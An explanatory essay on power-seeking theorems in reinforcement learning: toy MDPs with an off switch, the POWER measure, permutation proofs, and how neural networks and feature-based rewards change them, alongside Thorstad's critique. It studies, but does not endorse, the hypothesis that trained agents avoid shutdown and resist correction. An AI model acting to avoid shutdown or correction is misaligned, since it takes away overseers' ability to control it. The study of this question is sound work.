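# Power-seeking theorems over enumerated states, and what changes when rewards and policies are learned by neural networks

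## States, rewards, and the difference between a table and a neural network

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from numerical rewards. They formalise a hypothesis, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, that an agent with almost any goal will achieve more of it by staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping its options open. For years the hypothesis rested on informal argument, and sceptics replied that its proponents were attributing human instincts to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute with proofs in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

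The proofs of the power-seeking theorems treat an environment as a list of states, each with a freely chosen reward. Many of today's agents are neural networks, which keep no such list. A network computes its outputs for every state from the same parameters, so similar states tend to get similar outputs. How much of the theory applies to these agents depends on why the proofs require the list.

### A small environment with an off switch

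A Markov decision process (MDP) models an environment as states, actions and the probabilities of moving from state to state. For example, a robot might have four states called Dock, Lab, Store and Off. It starts at the Dock, where it can either move to the Lab or switch itself off. From the Lab or the Store, it can stay where it is or move to the other. Off is a terminal state, which means that every action taken there leads back to Off. Each action in this example has only one possible outcome, but the theorems also allow for random outcomes.

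A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. A reward function gives each state a number, such as 0 for the Dock, 0.2 for the Lab, 0.9 for the Store and 0.6 for Off. The discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count: a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ to the power *t*. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onward. Its optimal value is the highest value any policy achieves there, and an optimal policy achieves the optimal value in every state.

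With γ at 0.9, staying in the Store forever is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9, and staying Off is worth 6. The Lab is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.3, because the best plan there is to cross to the Store. At the Dock, the optimal policy goes to the Lab because 8.3 is greater than 6, which makes the Dock worth 0.9 × 8.3 = 7.47. If we swap the rewards of the Store and Off, being Off is worth 9 and the Lab is worth only 5.6, so the optimal policy switches the robot off at once.

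Turner and colleagues write this arithmetic as the product of two lists. The first holds the discounted number of visits that a policy makes to each state. For the trip through the Lab to the Store, these are 1 for the Dock, 0.9 for the Lab, 8.1 for the Store and 0 for Off. The second holds the reward for each state. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 7.47 again. The environment determines which lists of visits are possible, but the rewards can be anything, so one can hold the environment fixed and study how optimal policies change as the rewards vary.

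Authors differ on what reward an agent receives in a terminal state. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) set the reward to zero forever. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) let the agent receive the state's reward once. Turner and colleagues treat a terminal state like any other, so the agent receives its reward at every step. For example, there are six ways to assign rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to the Lab, the Store and Off. If the agent receives Off's reward at every step, switching off is optimal in the two assignments that give Off 0.9. If the agent receives that reward once or never, switching off is optimal in none of the six. Of the three conventions, the one Turner and colleagues use is therefore the most favorable to shutdown.

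The power-seeking claim is that in many finite environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. Here "most" means most of the ways to assign a given set of rewards to the states. An agent that has shut down has no options left, so most reward functions also make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues proved this for environments with certain symmetries, and they proved the part about shutdown for agents that maximise average reward, the limiting case as γ approaches 1. Their results cover only optimal policies in finite MDPs. They expected the main conclusions to hold more widely but did not prove it.

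### Storing values in a table, and computing them from shared weights

A table of four states fits on an index card. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto remark that there are far more possible camera images than atoms in the universe. With that many states, it is impractical for an agent to store what it has learned in a table with a separate entry for each one.

A tabular method stores a separate value estimate for every state. To update one state's estimate, the algorithm moves that entry part of the way toward a target based on experience and leaves the other entries unchanged. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that computes every state's estimate from a shared set of adjustable numbers, called weights. There are usually far fewer weights than states, so changing one weight changes the estimates for many states.

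Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe each state of a larger robot world: whether the battery is charged, whether the door is open, whether a person is in the room, and so on. Ten such features distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. A table of values holds 1,024 numbers. A linear function holds ten weights, one per feature, and estimates a state's value by adding up the weights of the features that are present:

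v(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + … + w₁₀x₁₀(s),

where xᵢ(s) is 1 if state *s* has feature *i* and 0 if it does not.

To learn, the algorithm takes a small step along the gradient, the direction in weight space that raises the estimate fastest. For a linear function the gradient is simply the list of features, so the update is

new w = old w + α × (target − estimate) × x(s),

where α is the step size. Let every weight start at 0 and let α be 0.1. The agent visits a state in which only the first three features are present, and learns that the value there should be 1. The error is 1, so the first three weights each rise by 0.1 and the other seven stay at 0. The estimate for the visited state rises from 0 to 0.3. So does the estimate for every other state with those three features, whatever its other seven look like. In general, the estimate for any state moves by α times the error times the number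 of features it has in common with the visited state.

| Features in common with the visited state | Number of states | Change with ten weights | Change with a weight for every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 128 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 2 | 384 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| 1 | 384 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| 0 | 128 | 0 | +0.1 |

A single update at one state changed the estimates for 896 states. With the same step size, a table would have raised the visited state's entry to 0.1 and left the other 1,023 unchanged. A table is a special case of a linear function, as Sutton and Barto ask their readers to show in an exercise. If each state has a feature that no other state has, updating one state's estimate doesn't change the others.

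Ten weights also limit which sets of values the function can represent. If the weight for "battery charged" is 1 and the other nine are 0, then 512 states have value 1 and 512 have value 0. Swapping the values of one charged state and one uncharged state takes two edits in a table. No choice of ten weights can produce the same result, because the old and new functions differ at only two states, while any two different linear functions of these features differ on at least half of the 1,024 states. The proofs of the power-seeking theorems rely on this kind of swap, applied to rewards instead of values.

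Adding features lets a linear function represent more tables. Designers often need extra features anyway, because a plain linear function cannot make the worth of one feature depend on another. In Sutton and Barto's example of a pole balanced on a cart, high angular velocity is bad if the pole is already leaning far over but good if it is swinging back upright. With a feature for every combination of the original ten, plus a constant, the function has 1,024 weights and can represent any table. But the same single update, shown in the last column of the table, still changes the estimates for all 1,024 states. What a function can represent is separate from how its updates spread, so anyone who argues that neural networks "are not tables" needs to specify which of the two they are relying on.

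The second is usually more informative for neural networks. A network with one hidden layer of enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy, so a large network doesn't have the limits that ten weights impose. The linear functions above use features that people supply, whereas a network's hidden layers compute features from the raw input. Training adjusts these layers along with the rest of the network, so which states the network treats as similar changes as it learns.

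For small steps, an update spreads between states by nearly the same formula as before, except that the inner product of the network's gradients at the two states replaces the number of shared features. Researchers call this product the neural tangent kernel. If it were zero for every pair of different states, the network would learn like a table. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) uses the kernel to measure how learning generalises across states and identifies that generalisation as one root cause of runaway value estimates. It also points out that the kernel stays fixed during training in extremely wide networks, so learning should closely resemble the linear case. However, according to *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026), the usual kernel assumptions do not fit ordinary reinforcement learning,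 which updates a network on small batches of data instead of the full set.

Measurements on working agents show that one update can affect many states. DQN, an agent that learned to play Atari video games, uses a network to estimate the value of each action in each state, and its greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimate. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that in a typical run, a single gradient update changes the greedy action in about 10% of all states. Much of this change may not improve the policy, which is why it is called churn. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines churn as the change in a network's outputs for states outside the batch it has just trained on. Its baseline is a hypothetical network whose outputs change only for states in the batch, as a table's would.

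Sharing parameters can also stop an estimate from reaching its correct value. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) describes a queueing problem in which one estimate made no progress towards its optimal value. Large errors in one direction moved the estimate about as much as small errors in the other. With a kernel close to that of a table, the large errors would have moved it more.

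### Three places where a theorem can assume a table

A power-seeking theorem can assume a table for the reward function that designers specify, the policy or value function that an algorithm learns, or the goal that a trained network may come to represent. Dropping the assumption for one of these does not drop it for the others. For example, a researcher can assign an arbitrary reward to every square of a grid and then train a neural network on those rewards, or build a reward from two features and solve for the optimal policy exactly.

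Turner and colleagues treat the specified reward as a table, which can be any list of numbers with one entry per state. Designers seldom write rewards that way. For example, Sutton and Barto describe a can-collecting robot that earns 1 for each can and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Those two rules determine the reward no matter how many rooms the building has. Most ways of shuffling the resulting numbers among the states would give a reward that no short rule describes. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers are more likely to specify some arrangements of the rewards than others, but their claims about "most" rewards count every arrangement equally. Later proofs deal with rewards built from features.

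The learned policy is also treated as a table, though less obviously. The theorems about optimal policies allow every combination of actions across states, so a policy's action in one state doesn't constrain its action in another. Some algorithms do reach such a policy. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of value estimates and updates each state's estimate from those of its neighbours until the estimates converge. But Turner objects in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that the theorems guaranteeing this kind of convergence do not apply to real agents, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. This objection would also apply to an agent that used a table, so it is separate from any objection about shared weights.

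*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the requirement of optimality with retargetability, which means that changing the rewards redirects a decision procedure's choices. For a neural network, the open question is whether new rewards redirect training as freely as they would change the entries in a table.

The goal a network learns to represent need not match the reward it was trained on. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner imagines agents that are rewarded for completing tasks but end up optimising something else that correlated with task reward during training. His essay of the same year gives a simple example in which the goal is the only red object the agent ever meets, so rewarding the agent for reaching the goal equally rewards it for reaching red objects.

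Krakovna and Kramar model the learned goal as a list of rewards, one per state, and allow any rearrangement of the entries for states that the agent never visited in training. A network that represents a goal presumably computes it from learned features. If so, the reward it assigns to an unfamiliar state depends partly on what that state has in common with familiar ones, and the entries can no longer be rearranged freely. One of Krakovna and Kramar's simplifying assumptions is that the agent learns a goal at all. For the most capable current systems, even the narrower question of whether they internally represent shutdown as a cost remains open, according to *The Veto Variable* (2026).

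## Proofs over enumerated states

How much this matters depends on how the proofs use the table. Turner and colleagues state all their results in terms of the lists of discounted visits described above, and the four-state robot example is large enough to illustrate nearly every step.

### Visits, optimal actions and POWER

The formal name for such a list is a visit distribution. Let e(s) be the list with a 1 in the entry for state *s* and a 0 in every other entry. A policy that takes the agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on has the visit distribution

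f = e(s₀) + γ e(s₁) + γ² e(s₂) + …

If outcomes are random, each term is an average over the states the agent might be in. The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. F(s) is the set of all the visit distributions that the agent can produce from *s*. From the Dock, the robot can produce four:

| Plan | Dock | Lab | Store | Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
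| Stay in the Lab | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross to the Store and stay | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Alternate between Lab and Store | 1 | 4.74 | 4.26 | 0 |

A plan's value is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, and the optimal plan has the highest value. The last row is a weighted average of the two above it, so the value of alternating can never exceed the values of both other plans, whatever the rewards are. Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution like this dominated, and they can leave it out of most of their arguments.

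The theory describes what optimal policies tend to do by assuming a probability distribution D over the reward functions the agent might have. The optimality probability of an action *a* in state *s*, written P_D(s, a, γ), is the probability that at least one optimal policy takes *a* in *s* when the reward function is drawn from D. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For the robot at the Dock, the optimality probability of going to the Lab is then 1/2 + γ/6, or 0.65 when γ is 0.9. When γ is close to 0, only the next state's reward matters much, and the Lab and Off are equally likely to have the higher reward. When γ is close to 1, going to the Lab is optimal roughly when either the Lab or the Store has a higher reward than Off, which happens two times in three.

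The second quantity is power itself. Turner and colleagues start from a view common among philosophers, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. If a reward function stands for a goal, the optimal value of a state measures how well the agent can achieve that goal from there, and averaging over D covers a range of goals. They make two adjustments. The agent has no control over the state it is already in, so they subtract that state's reward. Values also grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so they rescale them:

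POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over D of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of *s* under the reward function R.

With independent uniform rewards, the POWER of Off is 1/2, because the robot can only stay there and Off's reward averages 1/2. The POWER of the Lab is 2/3, because from the Lab the robot can have the Lab's reward or the Store's at every later step, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3. If the robot could visit the Store but had to leave after one step, the Lab's POWER would be (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. An option that the agent can use only every other step therefore raises POWER, but by less than one it can use at every step.

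An action seeks POWER, relative to another action, if it leads on average to states with at least as much POWER. Such an action can still be less likely to be optimal than the alternative. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. POWER averages how much reward the agent can get, whereas optimality probability measures how often an action is optimal, so the theory needs separate results for each.

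POWER also assumes the agent can use any policy that exists, including ones it could never find. An appendix to the paper points out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but we would not say that a person with the money for a ticket has the power to win. The appendix therefore defines a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. In its example, an agent that has found three of five terminal states has power equal to the average of the highest of three reward draws, and finding the other two states raises this to the average of the highest of five. The variant describes a trained network better, but the main theorems use the original definition.

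### Orbits, copies and the meaning of "most"

Both quantities depend on D. If D always gives Off a reward of 1 and every other state 0, then Off has POWER 1, the Lab has POWER 0, and switching off is optimal. Turner and colleagues need a way to compare this D with its alternatives before they can say that most rewards favour the Lab.

The method is to rearrange D, the distribution over reward functions. A permutation φ reassigns rewards among the states, for example by swapping the rewards of Off and the Lab. Applying φ to every reward function that D might produce gives a new distribution, φ·D. The orbit of D is the set of all distributions that permutations can produce from it. The D that always gives a reward of 1 to Off has an orbit with four members, one for each state that could receive the 1. The theory also covers a single known reward function, which is a special case of a distribution.

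Let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities that depend on the distribution, such as the POWER of the Lab and the POWER of Off. Then f₁ ≥most f₂ means that for every distribution D,

(number of members of D's orbit with f₁ > f₂) ≥ (number of members with f₁ < f₂).

Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which each member of the orbit has one ballot, and members for which the options tie abstain. The Lab "has more POWER for most distributions" if it wins or draws this vote in every orbit. As with other majority votes, most members may rank A above B, and most may rank B above C, without most of them ranking A above B above C.

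The condition for winning the vote concerns the environment. One set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first. In the table above, swapping the Lab and Off columns turns "switch off" into "stay in the Lab", which the robot can also do. The options available from the Lab therefore contain a copy of the one available from Off, plus the Store option.

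Proposition 6.6 concerns POWER. If F(s) contains a copy of the undominated part of F(s′), then for every γ from 0 to 1,

POWER_D(s, γ) ≥most POWER_D(s′, γ).

Proposition 6.9 concerns actions. Suppose that the visit distributions available after taking action *a* in state *s* contain a copy of those available after taking *a′*. If the agent cannot return to *s* after *a′*, then *a* seeks at least as much POWER as *a′* for most distributions. And if the agent at *s* can reach the states behind these two actions only by taking one of them (or an action with the same effect), then for every γ from 0 to 1,

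P_D(s, a, γ) ≥most P_D(s, a′, γ).

In both propositions, if the larger set has an undominated option outside the copy, the reverse inequality fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. The robot at the Dock meets all these conditions, with the Store as the extra option. So for most distributions, going to the Lab is at least as likely to be optimal as switching off, whatever the discount rate.

### Why the general shutdown result uses average reward

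The robot satisfies Proposition 6.9 only because the Lab is one step away and the robot can stay there. Suppose a corridor where the robot cannot stop separates the Dock from the Lab. Every plan that avoids shutdown now spends a step in the corridor, while the shutdown plan takes the robot straight to a state where it stays. Swapping columns cannot turn the shutdown plan into any of the other plans, so it has no copy among them.

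The conclusion can then fail as well. Suppose one of the five states has a reward of 0 and the others have a reward of 1. If the 0 is at Off, the robot should go to the Lab. If the 0 is in the corridor or the Lab, the robot should switch off, because any other plan passes through the zero-reward state or stays in it. If the 0 is at the Dock or in the Store, the two actions tie. Switching off is therefore better in two cases and worse in one, for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

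The vote depends on the reward the agent gives up along the way. An agent that maximises average reward ignores this loss, because a few steps make no difference to an average over infinitely many. In the corridor example, placing the 0 in the corridor or the Lab now produces a tie, which leaves one placement that favours the Lab and none that favours the alternative.

For such agents, Turner and colleagues replace visit distributions with recurrent state distributions, which record the fraction of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. The robot can spend all its time in the Lab, all of it in the Store, half in each, or all of it Off. Copies are much easier to find among these distributions, because if an agent can stay in either of two states forever, swapping those states turns one long-run outcome into the other, no matter how the agent gets there.

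Theorem 6.13 applies to two sets of long-run outcomes, L and L′, that the agent can reach from *s*. Suppose that L contains a copy of L′, and that neither set shares any states with the agent's other undominated long-run outcomes. Then

P_D(L, average) ≥most P_D(L′, average),

where P_D(L, average) is the probability that some outcome in L gives the highest average reward. Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state *x* in which the agent can stay forever. If the agent could also stay forever in some other state, then

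P_D(any long-run outcome except staying in *x*, average) ≥most P_D(staying in *x*, average).

With a third such state, the reverse inequality fails.

The corollary describes where an agent tends to end up, which doesn't always determine what it does next. For example, the corollary implies that a robot tends not to idle in the middle of a room forever, but the robot might still stop there briefly on its way elsewhere. An agent can't leave a terminal state, however, so one that tends to end up elsewhere must avoid entering it. Turner and colleagues use this reasoning to reach their conclusion about shutdown.

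A larger example is Pac-Man with its normal rules but arbitrary rewards. A ghost is about to catch the player on the left, and going left leads to a "game over" screen. Other directions lead to thousands of other long-run outcomes, so avoiding left is optimal for most reward functions. Each final screen counts as a separate state because it shows the board as it was when the game ended. The result therefore concerns dying immediately in this position, and many of the alternatives may be later deaths.

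Whether shutdown is likely to be optimal depends heavily on how the modeller divides up the states. It is unlikely when shutdown is a single Off state and the alternatives are many rooms. It becomes likely in Thorstad's Dreamland, a harmless shutdown region made of many connected states.

When the discount rate γ is just below 1, the paper proves only part of the same conclusion. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave the corresponding result for optimal actions to future work.

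### The swap behind the proofs

In the simplest case, the robot at the Dock can enter any of *n* rooms or switch itself off, and every choice is final. This gives *n* + 1 terminal states, one of which is shutdown. If no two of them have the same reward, the optimal choice is the state with the highest reward.

If Off has the highest reward in an arrangement, swapping the rewards of Off and Room 1 gives Room 1 the highest reward, so the robot should go there. Two different arrangements never become the same one after the swap, because repeating the swap restores the original. So at least as many arrangements favour a room as favour Off.

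A single swap shows only that the rooms win at least half of the arrangements. Here there are *n* swaps to choose from, one for each room. Each arrangement that favours Off therefore has *n* partners, one that favours Room 1, one that favours Room 2, and so on. No two arrangements share a partner, and every arrangement that favours a room is a partner of some arrangement that favours Off. It follows that

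share of arrangements that favour a room = n/(n + 1).

This is 2/3 with two rooms, 9/10 with nine, and 99/100 with 99. The count is exact because the environment is simple. For their general results, Turner and colleagues guarantee only half, and they leave open whether an environment with a million suitable swaps has a stronger tendency than an environment with one. Turner reports in his dissertation that under later bounds, which use a condition called multiple retargetability, the proportion of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows as more power is at stake.

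The swap also works for whole distributions. Suppose that under D, Off is more likely to be optimal than the rooms are. Let φ swap Off and Room 1, and write P_D(rooms) for the probability that some room is optimal. Then

P_φ·D(rooms) ≥ P_φ·D(Room 1) = P_D(Off) > P_D(rooms) ≥ P_D(Room 1) = P_φ·D(Off).

Both equalities hold because φ·D is D with the roles of Room 1 and Off swapped. The two "at least" steps hold because Room 1 is one of the rooms. The strict inequality is the assumption that D favours Off. Together, these steps show that φ·D favours the rooms, so each distribution in the orbit that favours Off has a separate partner that does not.

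The general proofs follow the same steps. A set of options replaces Off, its copy replaces Room 1, and the larger set containing the copy replaces the rooms. The extra conditions in Proposition 6.9 and Theorem 6.13 prevent the swap from changing the value of the agent's remaining options. If a third plan also passed through the swapped states, its value would change too, and it might become the best plan.

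### The theorems do not assume independent rewards

Figures such as 1/2, 2/3 and 0.65 assume independent uniform rewards, but the theorems are more general. The results about optimal actions hold for the orbit of any distribution over reward functions. The results about POWER require only that rewards be bounded, so that the averages exist. In the proofs, Turner and colleagues use independent rewards only as a counterexample to show that the reverse inequalities fail.

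Independence matters in another way, because it is one route to an orbit with a single member. Call a distribution exchangeable if relabelling the states leaves it unchanged, so that φ·D = D for every permutation φ. Every permutation then leads back to D, and D is the only voter in its own orbit. In that case f₁ ≥most f₂ reduces to

f₁(D) ≥ f₂(D).

Turner and colleagues point out that when rewards are independent and identically distributed, a statement about most permutations is also a statement about the distribution itself. Their argument also covers any other exchangeable distribution.

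Many exchangeable distributions have dependent rewards. For example, we could write 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 on four cards, shuffle them, and deal one to each of the robot's states. The distribution is exchangeable because the shuffle treats all four states alike, but the rewards are dependent because Off cannot get 0.9 if the Lab does. We could also draw independent, identically distributed rewards and then add the same random amount to each, which can make them as strongly correlated as we like without changing which state has the highest. In the example with *n* rooms, any exchangeable distribution that rules out ties makes entering a room optimal with probability exactly n/(n + 1).

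Independence is also not enough without identical distributions. Suppose that all rewards are drawn independently, with Off's uniform between 0.5 and 1 and every other state's uniform between 0 and 0.5. Switching off is then always optimal. The orbit has four members, one for each state that could have the high range. For an agent that maximises average reward, going to the Lab is certain to be optimal if the Lab or the Store has the high range, and optimal with probability 2/3 if the Dock has it. Going to the Lab is therefore more likely to be optimal than switching off under three of the four distributions, as the theorem requires, but the rewards in this example follow the fourth.

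Correlation between real rewards does not by itself violate the theorems' assumptions. It is a problem only if it treats some states differently from others. In that case, the theorems still hold for the orbit, but they don't determine what happens under the distribution we care about.

### What the proofs take from the table

Every version of the argument swaps the rewards of some states and leaves the rest unchanged. This is possible because each state has its own reward, which can take any value. A reward function with ten weights, like the value function described earlier, would not allow a swap between just two of its 1,024 states.

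The rearranged rewards must also still count as possible. This condition, called closure under permutation, holds automatically when every reward function is allowed, as Turner and colleagues usually assume. They state it explicitly in a lemma that covers narrower families of distributions. The condition fails easily. Suppose a designer considers only reward functions that give Off 0 and every other state a negative number, because running the robot costs money. Switching off is optimal for every one of them. Swapping the rewards of Off and the Lab would favour the Lab, but the designer has ruled out the resulting reward function.

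The definition of "most" gives every member of an orbit the same weight, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. If designers choose a shutdown-friendly arrangement nine times in ten, that arrangement still counts only once. An exchangeable distribution avoids this problem because its orbit has only one member, but assuming exchangeability means assuming that the distribution treats all states alike.

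A fourth requirement is that one set of options contain a copy of another. This depends on the environment, so it would remain even if a table gave the exact reward for every state. Irregular randomness can make exact copies hard to find, and the paper suggests studying sets that are almost similar.

### From most permutations to an actual agent

In the abstract of his dissertation, Turner moves from counting goals to predicting behavior. Since most goals conflict with ours, he writes, his theorems suggest that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that this kind of inference fails. An agent acts on the values it has, and facts about what it would do with permuted values do not affect its decisions. Thorstad calls this problem motivational inertness.

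Thorstad imagines an agent that can shut itself down or enter one of two rooms. It values shutdown at 3, the best states in one room at 2 and those in the other at 1, so it shuts itself down. Most permutations of these values would send it into a room instead. He argues that this should worry us only if the agent could easily have ended up with the permuted values, so that it wants to shut down only by luck. But the theory contains no account of training, so it gives no reason to think the agent could easily have ended up with them.

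Thorstad illustrates the point with a person who can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who prefers robbery, but this does not show that someone with an ordinary upbringing could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible crimes greatly increases the number of permutations that favour crime, but barely raises the chance that this person becomes a criminal. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent agent could similarly learn from far less than perfect training data that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

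Thorstad (2024) had already made a related objection in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He argues that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers will make, and that a theorem assuming nothing about those choices shows at most that designers should use some judgment. He says it may well be true that choosing a good reward function is hard, but this needs a separate argument.

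Turner and colleagues concede much of this in their paper. They say that one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking "in the absence of prior information", but that we do have such information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward. They also say that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. Still, they argue that good members of the orbit may be hard to specify. On this reading, the theorems provide a starting point, which is that accepting shutdown is the exception in a suitable environment, so something has to select for it. Thorstad would answer that training does. The theorems do not model training, so they cannot show how well it selects for accepting shutdown.

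Another reply is to bring training into the mathematics. Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability condition holds only if changing a decision procedure's parameters redirects its choices, which is closer to testing whether the permuted values are attainable. Krakovna and Kramar keep the rewards of states seen in training fixed and permute only the rest. Their approach also suggests a limit to Thorstad's analogy. Most people receive a great deal of guidance about robbery while growing up, so it is unsurprising that their values about it are stable, but an agent may have had no comparable guidance about a situation unlike any in its training.

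## Proofs for rewards built from features

Most permutations of a practical reward are rewards that no designer would use. For example, if we shuffled the rewards for a robot hand trained to solve a Rubik's cube, one state with the cube solved might get a high reward and another that differs only in lighting a low one.

Turner raised this objection to his own theorems, and in January 2022 he extended them to rewards of the form

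R(s) = feat(s) · α.

Here feat(s) is a list of measured features of the state *s*, and α is a list of weights, one per feature. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, as in the ten-feature value function. The proofs now permute the weights and leave the features alone. (Turner later judged this work technically correct but practically irrelevant to alignment, because of what rewards do in training.)

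Swapping two weights is coarser than swapping the rewards of two states. In the robot world with ten yes-or-no features, swapping the weights for "battery charged" and "door open" makes every state with a charged battery and a closed door trade rewards with the state that has a flat battery and an open door but is otherwise the same. That is 256 pairs of states. There are about 3.6 million ways to order ten weights, a tiny fraction of the ways to shuffle 1,024 rewards. The argument requires an allowed permutation that carries the options on the smaller side into the options on the larger side, but that permutation doesn't have to swap just two states, and none of these does.

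Permuting the feature weights always gives a rule as short as the original, but the new rule may not be sensible. If the two weights for Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot were swapped, it would earn 1 for each rescue and lose 3 for each can. Building rewards from features therefore resolves the objection that permuted rewards are too complicated to specify, but one can still object that nobody would want them.

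### Gridworlds where the swap works and where it fails

In Turner's first example, an agent starts in the middle of a small grid. The left side has a blank square and a triangle, and the right side has a blank square, a circle and a star. The agent can stay on any square it reaches but can't cross from one side to the other. It maximises average reward, so only the square where it settles matters.

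Suppose first that every square has its own reward. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves the general bound, which depends on how many non-overlapping copies of the smaller set of options fit inside the larger one. With *n* copies, the bound guarantees that the larger set is at least as good in n/(n + 1) of the permutations. Only one non-overlapping copy of two squares fits into three, so going right is guaranteed to be at least as good as going left in half of the permutations.

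Now let the features record only the shape under the agent:

| Side | Square | Triangle | Circle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | Triangle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Circle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Star | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Swapping the triangle feature with either the circle or the star feature turns the left side's rows into rows that the right side also has. The blank row is all zeros, so no permutation changes it. With these two copies, the guaranteed share rises to 2/3. If the weights are 3, 2 and 1, for example, the triangle gets the 3 in two of the six orders, and the agent goes right in the other four. If all three weights are negative, the agent prefers a blank square, and the two sides tie.

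The rise from 1/2 to 2/3 is partly an artefact of the bound. If all five squares have different rewards, the highest is on the right in 3/5 of the permutations, so the features raise the actual share only from 3/5 to 2/3. The share rises because the blank squares no longer have their own rewards, which leaves one shape on the left and two on the right, instead of two squares and three.

In the second grid, the features are the agent's coordinates, so the reward is R = α₁x + α₂y. From (0, 0) the agent can go up to (0, 1), where it must stay, or go right, which gives it a choice of (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1). With weights of −1 for x and 2 for y, going up is worth 2, and no square on the right is worth more than 0. After swapping the weights, going up is worth −1 and the square at (1, 0) is worth 2. Whenever going up is strictly better, swapping the weights makes going right better. So for any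 pair of weights, going right is at least as good as going up in at least half of the orderings.

The third grid looks even more symmetrical, but the theorem does not apply to it. Going left gives the agent a choice of (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), and going right gives it a choice of (1, 0) and (1, 1). Swapping x and y turns (−1, 0) into (0, −1), which is not on the right, and leaves (−1, −1) where it was, so neither side contains a copy of the other.

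It has to be silent, because the conclusion would be false. If both weights are −1, the best square on the left is worth 2 and the best on the right is worth −1. Swapping two equal weights changes nothing, so the whole orbit favours going left. In general, the best square on the right is worth α₁ plus the larger of 0 and α₂, and the best on the left is worth −α₁ plus the larger of 0 and −α₂. The difference is

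2α₁ + α₂,

so the agent goes right exactly when this is positive. Reversing the signs of both weights always reverses the choice. If the designer is as likely to choose any pair of weights as its negative, neither direction has an advantage.

Features can also weaken a strong tendency. In a world with 1,000 final states in which the agent is alive and one in which it is dead, a separate reward for each state gives a ratio of 1,000 to 1 in favour of survival. If the reward instead depends on just two features, one for being alive and one for being dead, there are only two ways to order their weights, and one of them favours death. The ratio falls to 1 to 1 because a single swap between features replaces all 1,000 swaps between states.

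This is relevant to Thorstad's Dreamland, the large and harmless shutdown region that the state-counting theorems make attractive. Thorstad considers the reply that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the states in Dreamland are and value them alike. He sympathises with this reply, but points out that it gives up the way of counting that made shutdown look unlikely. Features make his point precise. A feature for "in Dreamland" cancels the advantage of having many dream states, but a feature for "alive" cancels the advantage of having many living states in the same way. Anyone who wants only one of these results has to defend a particular choice of features.

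### When swapping weights acts like swapping states

Turner gives a sufficient condition for a symmetry among states to carry over to features. Let φ be a permutation of the states and ψ a permutation of the features. The two operations must commute, which means that moving to the permuted state and reading off its features gives the same list as reading off the original features and permuting them:

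feat(φ(s)) = ψ · feat(s).

In the grid with shapes, φ swaps the triangle square with the circle square and one blank square with the other. If we apply φ to the triangle square, we get the circle square, whose features are (0, 1, 0). We get the same result if we take the triangle square's features, (1, 0, 0), and swap the first two entries. For a blank square, both methods give (0, 0, 0).

A short calculation shows why this is enough. If we permute the weights by ψ, the reward of the state φ(s) becomes

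feat(φ(s)) · (ψ · α) = (ψ · feat(s)) · (ψ · α) = feat(s) · α.

The last step holds because permuting both lists in the same way doesn't change the sum of their products. The result is the reward that *s* had before. Permuting the weights therefore moves rewards between states just as φ would, so the original swapping proof still applies.

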